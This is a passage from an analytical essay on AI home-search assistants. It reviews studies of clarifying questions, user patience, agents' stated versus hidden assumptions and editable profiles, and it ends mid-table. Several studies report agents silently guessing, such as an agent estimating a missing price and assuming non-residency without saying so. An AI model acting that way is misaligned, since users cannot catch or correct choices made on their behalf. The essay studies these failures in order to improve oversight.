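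If the couple ask for calm and buy a house on a 64-decibel street, they could therefore have done so for several reasons. Perhaps nothing quieter was for sale under $600,000 that spring. Perhaps the nurse changed to day shifts, or the bedroom windows turned out to block the noise. Or perhaps they loved the garden and forgot about the noise. To tell these apart, a researcher would need the couple's original wishes, a list of every house they could have afforded at the time, and their opinion of the house a year after buying it. A property site could collect most of this.

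Salon and Kats (2019), in *The Role of Transport in How We Choose Where to Live*, studied how 46 households around Phoenix, Arizona, chose the homes they had recently bought. Price was a binding limit for most of them, and nearly half had moved because of a major life change. Beyond that, the households varied greatly, even when they were similar in age and make-up. The researchers interviewed only 12 of the 46 households, and a single estate agent described the other 34, so most of the accounts come from someone who watched the decision from outside.

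Leishman, Aspinall and colleagues (2004), in *Preferences, quality and choice in new-build housing*, studied buyers of new homes in Glasgow and Edinburgh. In focus groups, most said they had visited estates in several areas, then chosen the neighbourhood, estate and house as a package. That fits the idea that people judge a home as a whole. Yet when 400 people made controlled choices between homes that differed in eight features, such as price, location and garden, the researchers could estimate what each feature was worth to them. Two groups of mostly young, childless buyers differed sharply despite their similar backgrounds, as one cared least about location and the other cared about it most.

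The closest evidence on light is *The Relevant Influence of Apparently Minor Housing Attributes in People's Housing Choice* (Molina, MacGregor and colleagues, 2021), which reports interviews with 42 people in Wellington and Santiago who had recently searched for a home. Price, size, type and location mostly decided which homes they went to see. The homes they visited were therefore similar in these respects, so daylight, dampness, insulation or the kitchen could decide between them. Visitors were often noticing such things for the first time.

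The interviews were about comfort at home, which probably encouraged people to talk about light and warmth. Some of what mattered late in the search was not a feeling. One person checked whether the kitchen hood vented outside, and an assistant could ask the seller about that. Another ruled out every west-facing house because it would be hot in summer, and a program can apply that rule before anyone visits. Buyers leave many details to the viewing only because listings omit them.

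### Feelings at a viewing can mislead too

Walking through a house is better than looking at its photographs, but sellers can prepare for a visit as well. They can paint, tidy, open the curtains and choose the time of the visit. Zillow also helps sellers shape buyers' impressions. On the earnings call where he described the ChatGPT app, Wacksman also promoted AI virtual staging, which adds furniture to listing photographs. A couple may arrive already fond of a living room because of furniture that was never in it.

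Buyers also misread what they see. Some of the people Molina and colleagues interviewed assumed that a house with many lamps must get little daylight. But an owner may simply like lamps, or may hide them before the visit, so the sun calculation described earlier is a better guide.

The weather affects purchases that people will live with for years. Meghan Busse and colleagues analysed more than 40 million vehicle sales and found in 2015 that the choice of a convertible or a four-wheel drive depended heavily on the weather at the time. The buyers had presumably all driven or at least sat in their cars, but the weather still influenced them. A couple who visit a house on the first warm Saturday in April may also be responding to the weather rather than the house.

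A viewing also leaves things out. It lasts perhaps half an hour, usually when both partners are free, but the nurse needs to know how noisy the bedroom is at noon on a Tuesday. The couple can't experience the commute during a viewing either. The economists Alois Stutzer and Bruno Frey found that people in Germany with longer commutes were less satisfied with their lives, although in theory a better home or higher pay should have made up for the journey. Some of them may have underestimated the commute when they chose where to live.

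Buyers' later opinions are a poor check on whether they chose well. Leishman and colleagues warn that people who have just made the biggest financial commitment of their lives are reluctant to admit that the house is less than ideal. The poster experiment could detect regret partly because the posters were free.

Criteria the couple wrote before visiting any houses are useful here because neither a seller nor the weather can change them. If the table limits bedroom noise to 60 decibels, a sunny garden won't alter the noise map. The couple can still relax the limit, but they will know they are doing it.

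### Criteria for the shortlist, feeling for the choice

The usual compromise is to use criteria to choose which houses to visit and feelings to choose among them. A rough calculation shows when this works. In it, each of 200 affordable houses has one score for how well it meets the criteria and another for how it will feel to live there. The two scores are independent and matter equally, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The couple visit ten houses, the average in the Apartment Therapy survey, and choose among them by feeling alone. The table gives the expected scores of the house they choose.

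| How they choose | Table score | Felt score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the top house in the table without a visit | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Visit ten houses at random | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Visit the top ten in the table, with perfect impressions | 2.04 | 1.54 | 3.58 |
| The same, with impressions half right | 2.04 | 0.77 | 2.81 |
| The same, visiting each house twice | 2.04 | 0.97 | 3.01 |

"Half right" means that the impression from one visit correlates at 0.5 with how the house will feel in the long run. The second visit in the last row must be independent of the first, so it should be at a different time of day and in different weather.

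Narrowing the options by criteria and then choosing by feeling easily beats using either one alone if impressions are reliable, but if they are only half right, visiting ten houses is barely better than buying the top-scoring one unseen. The couple could do better by also considering the table scores when they choose, but the reliability of a viewing still matters a great deal. No reported study has measured it for homes. An assistant could help by arranging one visit for a weekday at noon, suggesting that the couple try the commute at rush hour, and telling a buyer who wants a "solid" car to drive it over the potholes near home instead of the dealer's smooth route.

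The strict version of the view, which keeps calm out of the search completely, also makes the couple less likely to visit a house that feels calm. Suppose one affordable house in ten would feel calm to them. If the assistant ignores calm, ten visits give them about a 65% chance of seeing at least one such house. If using a crude stand-in such as street noise raises the share on the shortlist to three in ten, the chance rises to 97%. The assistant should therefore use its stand-ins to choose which houses the couple visit, even if it leaves them to judge which ones feel calm.

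Nobody seems to have tested this division of labour on people buying homes, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people can say how much they care about features in a table, and Molina and colleagues' interviews suggest that many buyers already search in roughly this order. The advice not to demand reasons after a visit relies on the jam and poster experiments, which were small and used cheap items.

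The couple's feelings about a house will sometimes conflict with the table, and what they should do depends on which one favours the house. If a house passes every test but the nurse gives it 2 out of 5 for calm, they can drop it without explaining why, because there are nine others and a mistake would lose them one good option. If a house at 66 decibels feels wonderful on a Sunday afternoon, buying it because of that feeling could cost $36,000 to undo. The nurse should go back on a working day and lie down in the bedroom for an hour before they make an offer.

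## Do clarifying questions lead to better choices?

Much of the evidence that clarifying questions help comes from simulated buyers, which don't lose patience with questions or skim the shortlist as real buyers may. Some researchers have tested clarifying questions on people instead, and they measured different things.

If the couple answer two questions about "calm", the shortlist may fit their wishes better, they may feel better understood and enjoy the search more, and they may buy a house that suits them better than the one they would otherwise have bought. Each of these benefits can occur without the others. The couple could get an excellent shortlist and still pick the one noisy house on it, or they could be very happy with an assistant that sent them to the wrong part of town.

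### Better answers

Some of the best evidence that good questions improve an answer comes from image generation rather than shopping. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about details missing from a request. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered by questioning a simulated user.

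They then ran a preregistered study, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. Seventy-six people each completed six rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, described it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant rewrote the description, and an image generator turned it into a picture. The trained model asked the questions in half the rounds and the untrained model in the other half.

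| Average per round | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 2.81 | 4.90 |
| Time taken | 440 seconds | 534 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 267 | 195 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.016 | 0.0085 |

The last row compares the final picture with one generated from the participant's first description. With the trained model, people answered about two fewer questions, though they read and typed more for each one, and they gained nearly twice as much. Both gains are small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. The trained model had a clear advantage when people answered three to five questions but not when they answered none or one, so its questions probably caused the difference.

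Pranav M R and colleagues had also trained a version on simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, in the hope that it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better than the other version, even with impatient simulated users, so they left it out of the study with people.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had a correct answer to give. The couple have no such reference for "calm". The study therefore supports asking people for things they know but forgot to mention, such as the nurse's working hours. It is much weaker evidence for asking about wishes they haven't yet formed. The study also did not measure whether people liked the final pictures better.

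Poor questions can do harm. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people use a search engine to research topics such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. One group saw no clarifying questions, while the other saw questions that experts and pilot users had graded for quality. A good one was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by a list of places. A poor one offered information about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

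| Questions shown | Relevant results found | Session time | Results per minute | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 67 seconds | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Only good ones | 2.96 | 90 seconds | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Only poor ones | 2.17 | 69 seconds | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| One with every search, including a good one | 2.47 | 109 seconds | 1.4 | 3.32 |

People who saw only good clarifying questions found about one more relevant result than people who saw none, and they were more satisfied. But individual results varied so much that the differences in results found and time taken, compared with the group that saw no questions, were not statistically significant. People who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied, even though they found slightly more relevant results than people who saw none, so satisfaction was an unreliable measure of search success.

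A good question after a poor one improved satisfaction only slightly, to an average of 3.04, compared with 2.97 in sessions where one poor question followed another. If the couple's assistant opens with a pointless question, the couple may pay less attention when it asks about noise.

In a larger experiment reported in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions improved both search results and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. They concluded that asking nothing may be better than asking a middling question. The smaller experiment doesn't fully support this, because people who saw only middling questions gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.63, almost the same as for good ones.

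### How many questions people will answer

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed each participant a product from Amazon, took it off the screen, and had a program try to find it by asking questions. Participants could reply "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each reply they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time. For one group, the program replaced mistaken replies with the correct answers, while for the other it used every reply as given. *Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) describe smaller studies in which people also answered a program's questions about a target product.

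| Study | People | Average questions answered per product | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, program given the correct answers | 53 | 11.4 | 17.3% |
| Zou and colleagues, program given people's own answers | 48 | 21 | 12.2% |
| *Learning to Ask* | 26 | 9 | 12% |
| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 21 | 15 | 1.5% |

These averages probably overstate buyers' patience. The participants were paid, and a few very persistent people pulled the averages up (the medians in the first two rows are 7 and 14). In *Learning to Ask*, people answered nine questions on average but afterwards said they would be willing to answer six.

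People in the first group also answered quickly, taking about 7 seconds per question, or about 80 seconds for 11 questions. In the picture study, where people had to type descriptions, they stopped after three to five. Patience may therefore depend more on time and effort than on the number of questions, so an interruption budget for house hunters might work better if set in minutes.

Progress also affects people's willingness to keep answering questions. When the program had the correct answers, 77% of people stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired. When it used their own answers, mistakes sent it in the wrong direction, and only 38% stopped because they had found the product, while 34% stopped because they were tired. Fewer people also found the program helpful, 66% compared with 84%. The couple may happily answer a seventh question if the sixth visibly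 improved the shortlist.

People made these mistakes even though they had read the product's description shortly before. Excluding "not sure" replies, about 81% of the answers in the first group and 87% in the second were correct. These rates are close to the 80% assumed earlier in calculating the value of a question about "calm", although people may find questions about a feeling harder to answer than questions about a product they have just seen. People answered a few of the questions wrong almost every time, so a developer could remove many of the errors by testing questions on people.

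### More satisfied users

Unlike most of these studies, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) tested questions on people who had a real problem of their own. In its four studies, a total of 163 people in the US asked AI systems about their own health. In the first, ten people tried one assistant that answered immediately and another that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the one that asked questions first, and several compared it to talking to a doctor or another person.

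In the second study, only one participant in ten directly answered the assistant's questions. Its replies were long, the questions appeared in different places, and people often missed them or thought they were rhetorical. "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about," said one. The researchers therefore tried putting the questions in one column and the answer so far in another. An assistant helping someone buy a house may also get no reply if it puts a question about noise below a description of six houses.

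In the fourth study, 130 people used this two-column assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes each. The two-column assistant asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. People rated the two-column assistant more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference for which had helped them more with their goal or which they would use next time.

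The studies didn't check whether the information was correct or whether anyone made a better decision about their health. The two assistants differed in layout as well as in how many questions they asked, so layout may explain part of the difference in ratings. Before seeing any houses, the couple might similarly praise an assistant for understanding them.

People are less keen on questions when they see a complete answer beside them. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, showed 50 people requests that others had sent to chatbots, each with a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a question meant to provoke thought. Across 230 judgments, people most often preferred the direct answer. They were more open to questions when the request was for advice or involved a dilemma, which describes a house purchase fairly well. The comparison put the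 questions at a disadvantage, because participants never saw the better answer that a reply might have produced.

### Less checking after answering questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how questions affect people's decisions, and its results are the least encouraging. Its 180 participants each faced three everyday decisions from a set of six: renting an apartment, buying a car, buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York and arranging a group dinner.

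Each decision had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In the apartment scenario, rent plus heat and hot water could not exceed $1,550 a month, the deposit could not exceed one month's rent, and the viewing had to be within seven days. One open preference was whether the renter would rather have more space or a shorter ride home.

Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options, and the assistant's recommendation followed their choices. It didn't ask about the third part. The other half got a recommendation straight away, based on preferences picked at random. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For people who had answered questions, one broken requirement belonged to a part the assistant had asked about and the other to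 the part it hadn't.

For example, someone who wanted more space might be offered a roomy apartment for $1,490 a month, with another $105 for heat and hot water. That comes to $1,595, $45 over the limit. In the car scenario, the seller had to deliver the car within 30 days, but a faulty recommendation described a car that would be ready in three weeks and delivered two weeks later. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault with simple arithmetic. They then chose which parts of the recommendation to change, or accepted it as it was.

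| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty | 39% | 52% |
| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Fault in the part it hadn't asked about | – | 43% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
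| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied. People requested changes for reasons of taste on 11% of recommendations, down from 19%. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, presumably because these suited them better.

People who were asked clarifying questions accepted more of the correct recommendations, but they also accepted more of the faulty ones. Without questions, people accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. So the questions made people more willing to accept any recommendation, but barely better at telling good ones from bad. Most of the additional faulty recommendations they accepted had faults in something the assistant had asked about. When the fault was in something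 it hadn't asked about, people accepted 43% of the faulty recommendations, not much more than the 39% in the group without questions.

Suppose the assistant asks the nurse whether she would rather have a bedroom at the back or very good windows, and she chooses the back. It then recommends a house with a back bedroom where the noise is 64 decibels, above her limit of 60. These results suggest she would be more likely to miss the excess noise than a fault in something the assistant had never raised, such as the size of the garden.

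Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is *grounding*, the linguists' term for how people in conversation ask and answer questions until they are satisfied that they understand each other well enough to continue. Once the assistant has asked about the bedroom and used the answer, the nurse may regard the bedroom as settled. The second is that a recommendation that matches what she has just chosen looks right, so she reads it less critically. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who answered a question also got a recommendation that followed the answer. In a further experiment, researchers could give the assistant some participants' preferences without asking those participants anything, then see whether they check less carefully too.

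The questions didn't significantly raise people's general trust in the assistant, so the effect seems to come from believing that this particular task was under control. Some of the time saving may also be harmless, because people who had answered questions already knew the options, and the researchers didn't count the time they had spent answering.

At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. People said they had noticed 50% of the faults without clarifying questions and 40% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In about a quarter of the cases where people said they had noticed the fault, they had kept the faulty part anyway. Some may have decided that $45 over the limit was acceptable, and others may have claimed to notice something they hadn't.

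People would probably behave differently in a real purchase. Participants in the experiment didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the car. They were given an imaginary person's requirements and earned about £3 for about 17 minutes' work. The nurse is unlikely to forget her own need for sleep. But a real home search involves far more than three requirements, and the couple will be tired by the fortieth listing.

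The researchers also wrote the recommendations in advance and put a fault in two of every three. This made the effect easier to measure, but it meant that questions could not prevent mistakes, which is one of their main purposes. Real assistants may make far fewer mistakes, as the models in Lo's rental experiment did, although OpenAI's shopping feature did much worse in its own tests.

The value of the extra acceptance depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much a mistake costs. If one recommendation in ten is faulty, the acceptance rates above imply that, out of every 1,000 recommendations, questions would lead people to accept about 135 more correct ones and 13 more faulty ones. That is a good exchange for lamps, but for houses, accepting a correct recommendation immediately may save the couple only another round of searching, while acting on a faulty one could cost them $36,000.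 If the harm from accepting a faulty recommendation is more than about ten times the benefit of immediately accepting a correct one, the extra acceptance is harmful on balance. The questions may still be worthwhile if they lead the assistant to much better houses.

The usual calculation of the value of information leaves out changes in how carefully the buyer checks the results. If answering a question makes the couple less likely to catch a bad shortlist, the question is worth less than its calculated value.

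Zheng and colleagues recommend that an assistant check its work most carefully in the parts it has asked about, since the user probably won't. It could also invite the user to compare the result with their requirements. The experiment included neither remedy.

### What a study of real purchases would have to measure

None of these studies followed anyone through an expensive purchase, so we still don't know whether clarifying questions lead people to better homes or cars. A property site could find out by randomly assigning willing buyers to an assistant that asks a few questions, one that infers preferences from the homes they have saved, or one that searches using only their request. Before the search, partners buying together would separately write down what they wanted and which conditions were firm.

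The site would also need a list of every home the couple could have afforded, as it would in a study of why buyers depart from their stated wishes. Planting faults in a real search would be wrong, but researchers could look for naturally occurring faults and see which ones buyers caught before a visit, before an offer or only after moving in.

| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Better answer | Share of recommended homes that meet every firm condition, and whether a clearly better one was available that day |
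| More satisfied user | Each partner's rating of the assistant soon after the search, before they know how the purchase turns out |
| Better final choice | A year after the move, bedroom noise, the nurse's sleep, money spent on putting things right, and whether each partner would choose the home again |

The last row needs more than a satisfaction score because, as Leishman and colleagues warned, people who have just bought a home are reluctant to admit its faults. Noise readings and repair bills are harder to dismiss. The researchers should also count people who gave up the search. Otherwise, an assistant that wears out less patient users could score well because only the satisfied ones remain.

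Such a study would need final results from about 390 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) in how well people's homes suit them. In de Groot's Dutch records, only about a third of people who intended to move did so within two years. If half of those who moved also answered a survey a year later, each group would need to start with about 2,350 people.

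Studying renters would give results sooner than studying home buyers. Tenants usually choose a home within weeks, and many have to decide after a year whether to stay. Renewals depend on rent increases and new jobs as well as on whether the home suits the tenant, but random assignment should spread those influences evenly across the groups. Car buyers would also be easier to follow than home buyers, and researchers could ask them after a winter of driving whether the car still feels solid.

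## Do buyers notice and correct stated assumptions?

When an assistant guesses what the couple mean, it relies on them to catch its bad guesses, and whether they can depends first on what it tells them. Suppose the search goes wrong over "close enough to town". The assistant may have left the property site's default radius of ten miles in place without considering distance, which makes the assumption *unrecognised*. It may have noticed that "town" could mean the station or the nurse's hospital and chosen the station without saying so, which makes the assumption *hidden*. Or it may have written above the results that it took "town" to mean the station, which makes the assumption *stated*. The couple can correct a stated assumption in a few seconds, but they would have to work out the other two kinds from a list of houses that all look reasonable.

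### How often agents state what they assumed

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what research agents do when a question leaves something out. These agents run a series of web searches and write a long report with citations. The team collected 203 questions that three junior researchers had reworded after getting an unsatisfactory report. In 176 cases, the new version added something missing from the original. Of these 176, 45% specified scope, such as a period or place, 37% added a precise technical term and 33% stated a preference about the answer.

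Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. A language model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for the missing detail, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. These are the results on one of the tests, ResearchQA, when the questions had lost all three kinds of detail:

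| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The rates depended on the test. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption for 51% of such questions and showed no awareness for 48%.

Some responses in the last column may contain hidden assumptions, because an agent can notice a gap without showing it, as the older models that Su and Cardie tested often did. Those models also explained ambiguity differently from people, who often pointed to missing scope. The models did so much less often and were more likely to point to several things sharing a name. A model like that might check whether there are two towns called Springfield but overlook how far the couple are willing to walk.

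Newer models seem to state their assumptions more often. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested models on predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment, using a procedure that is valid only under certain assumptions. An initial set of models named at least one of these assumptions in 2.4% of the relevant responses, and a set of frontier models did so in 21.1%. On child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of 30 responses. These results may not carry over to this couple's search, because statistics textbooks list the assumptions behind a standard method but not what the couple might mean by "town".

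A developer can also look for assumptions in what the model did. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model write a program and list the choices the programmer never specified, with each choice linked to the code so that the programmer can revise it. A home search is easier to inspect because it consists largely of filters. An ordinary program could compare each filter with the couple's message and flag any that has no matching words. It would catch the ten-mile radius even if the radius never appeared in the model's reasoning.

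### Why answers with stated assumptions scored worse

Wen and colleagues had another model score every report on how well it answered the complete question. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu's average fell from 0.79 to 0.62 when the question lost its scope, and to 0.29 when it lost everything. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. In one example, the complete question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, the report was mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved. A home search can fail in the same way if it returns correct prices and walking times for the wrong part of town.

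In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the harder gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. This could have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 of 100 requests have a mild gap that costs 5 points and 20 have a serious gap that costs 30. An agent states its assumption for 8 of the mild ones and 12 of the serious ones. The answers with stated assumptions lose 20 points on average and the others lose 7.5, even though stating the assumptions changed nothing. To separate the effect of stating an assumption from the effect of the gap's difficulty, a researcher would have to give an agent the same requests with and without an instruction to state its assumptions.

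The scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that someone can correct it. In one question about a worm-trapping fungus, the researchers replaced the species name with "a fungus". The report's stated scope was "two closely related, evidence-rich systems", and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that line could have supplied the name, but the experiment had no user.

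Removing preferences did less harm than removing scope, and the drop was often not statistically significant. But the preferences in this study were mostly requests about the answer, such as a comparison of strengths and weaknesses, and the tasks were research questions, not purchases, so the result doesn't mean that an assistant can safely guess at "calm". The result for scope is easier to apply to the couple, since the meaning of "town" decides which houses they see.

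### What people do with a list of assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of people supervising Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company had it calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and they didn't get the right answer either. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents can claim a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching.

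The agent seems to have taken that assumption from the website's design. Visitors to the aquarium's site have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed they were not residents. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed visitors were residents.

The researchers then designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and links it to the evidence. In the final study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Each person saw four answers with this display and four with the agent's ordinary record of its steps.

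| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The display helped people work faster but hardly made them more accurate. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One participant justified a judgement by saying that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but an assumption can make sense and still be wrong for a particular buyer.

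With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain. The participants were also checking answers to someone else's questions, while the couple know whether they meant the station. The couple should therefore be better at catching a wrong assumption about their own wishes than the participants were at catching wrong answers. They have no such advantage with an assumption about a fact, such as the accuracy of a noise map.

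Several participants wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and then have the agent redo the task. Three disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them. The display in the experiment did not allow edits, so the study tested whether people notice assumptions but not what happens when they can correct them.

The value of a question, calculated earlier, depends on the catch rate. If the couple are sure to correct a list based on the wrong meaning of "calm", a question that they answer correctly adds only 1.5 points. If they catch the mistake 13 times in 24, the question adds about 9 points, or $900 for the house under the same invented figures, and stating the assumption is then a poor substitute for asking.

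People may also overlook the assumptions that matter most. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about possible mistakes by AI agents doing data analysis. The most frequent mistake, at 56%, was assuming how the data were organised without checking. Yet warnings about how an agent had interpreted the data and the subject attracted less attention than other warnings. Participants revised two of them and queried one.

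Outside an experiment, people may make few corrections. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate policy on behalf of absent users. Users could edit everything their agent had written or remembered about them, and a weekly email pointed them to the action that seemed most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The agents may usually have been right, but in one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, which suggests that they were partly expressing the model's habits. The couple have a stronger reason to check a search for their own home than most people have to check a debate they didn't attend.

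### Profiles that people can read and edit

An assumption can outlast one search if the assistant stores it in a profile of the buyer. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argued that recommenders should describe people in short, readable summaries instead of lists of numbers. People could then correct mistakes, such as a passing interest that the system treats as permanent. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes typical edits as deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies of recommenders that use such summaries have found them about as accurate as existing ones.

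Meta now uses editable profiles on a large scale. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that shows people their inferred interests and lets them add or remove entries. When 393 users rated 7,261 entries, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected things they had looked at without being interested, and 29% reflected temporary interests. House hunters often browse in both ways. The couple may open a listing for a mansion out of curiosity, or look at flats for a week after a discouraging viewing.

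A user's edit in this system outranks anything the system infers later, and it quickly affects what the user sees. On average, 79.6% of the interests that a user added led to a matching video the same day. When the researchers switched off the parts that act on additions, a similar measure fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removals are harder to enforce because related videos can still get through. An extra step that also demoted similar videos reduced the same-day reappearance of unwanted interests by 11.8%.

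A profile that looks right may still produce poor recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well it worked. The couple could approve the sentence "You like quiet streets" while the search applies it with a poor noise map, so they also need to see how it changes the list of houses.

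Assistants for other kinds of work are generally less open to correction. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended tasks such as writing, coding and design, and found that these systems rarely represent what the user wants in a form the user can inspect, revise and reuse. They seldom record which parts came from the user and which from the system, and almost none distinguish a tentative wish from a firm one. The review left out systems that mainly make recommendations, so it offers little direct evidence about shopping. But a home-search assistant could easily make the same mistakes. If the husband says that a courtyard might be nice, the assistant could turn this into a filter, and three weeks later neither of them may remember that the wish was tentative.

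### What a useful statement contains

"I assumed you want somewhere convenient" gives the couple nothing to correct. A useful statement has five parts:

- **The buyer's words.** Quoting them shows which part of the request the assistant was interpreting. If it has no words to quote, as with the ten-mile radius, it should say so. This also keeps a record of who contributed what, which matters because people can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, as Ram and colleagues note.
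- **The reading chosen.** It should be specific enough to check, and it should say whether the assistant used it to remove houses or only to put them in order.
- **The basis.** If the assistant favours gardens because ten of the couple's eleven saved listings have one, they can reply that nearly every house in their budget has a garden. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) supports showing the evidence. People in that study reviewed ratings that an AI had inferred about them next to examples of their behaviour, and this led them to revise or negotiate their ratings of themselves. The evidence can therefore also talk people out of a view that was right, so the assistant should label a guess as a guess.
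- **What it excluded.** The couple can't notice a house that isn't there. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants especially liked assumptions that pointed to other possible options.
- **How to change it.** The couple should be able to pick another reading and see a new shortlist straight away.

Suppose the assistant has searched for the couple's home without asking them anything. With invented figures, its most important statement could read:

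> You didn't say which part of town you meant by "close enough to town", so I guessed within a 15-minute walk of the railway station. That limit removed 120 of the 200 houses in your budget. You can choose the hospital, the main street or a longer walk instead.

The assistant decides the order of its stated assumptions by repeating the search with the next most likely reading of each phrase and counting how many of the ten shortlisted houses change.

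| Buyer's words | Reading used | Basis | Houses removed | Other reading tried | Shortlisted houses that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close enough to town" | 15-minute walk from the station | A guess | 120 of 200 | 20-minute drive from the hospital | 8 of 10 |
| "Calm" | 60 decibels at most on the bedroom side | Night shifts in the calendar the nurse shared | 32 of the remaining 80 | Not overlooked by neighbours | 5 of 10 |
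| "Full of light" | Direct sun in the living room at noon in midwinter | A guess | None, affects only the order | Large windows facing any direction | 2 of 10 |

The second row uses only one of the meanings of "calm" that the couple worked out earlier. If the husband reads this row, he can see that the assistant has ignored privacy.

Below the statements, the assistant shows a near miss, a $560,000 house on a 52-decibel street with winter sun in the living room. The assistant removed it because it is a 17-minute walk from the station. The couple may have no opinion about a 15-minute limit in the abstract, but they can tell at once whether they would walk two more minutes for this house. If they would, they can raise the limit to 20 minutes, which also brings back the other houses within a 15- to 20-minute walk.

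After a correction, the assistant should recheck houses it rejected in earlier weeks. On Low and colleagues' website, a correction changed what an agent wrote in future debates but not what it had already written in the user's name. A home search with the same flaw would apply the 20-minute limit only to new listings, so the couple would never see the house that came up a fortnight ago. The assistant should also record whether its guess was wrong or the couple changed their minds, because only a wrong guess is a reason to check other guesses made on the same basis.

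### Before the search, beside a result or before payment

The assistant can state an assumption at several points, and the couple can judge different things at each.

| When | What the couple can judge | What suits this point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
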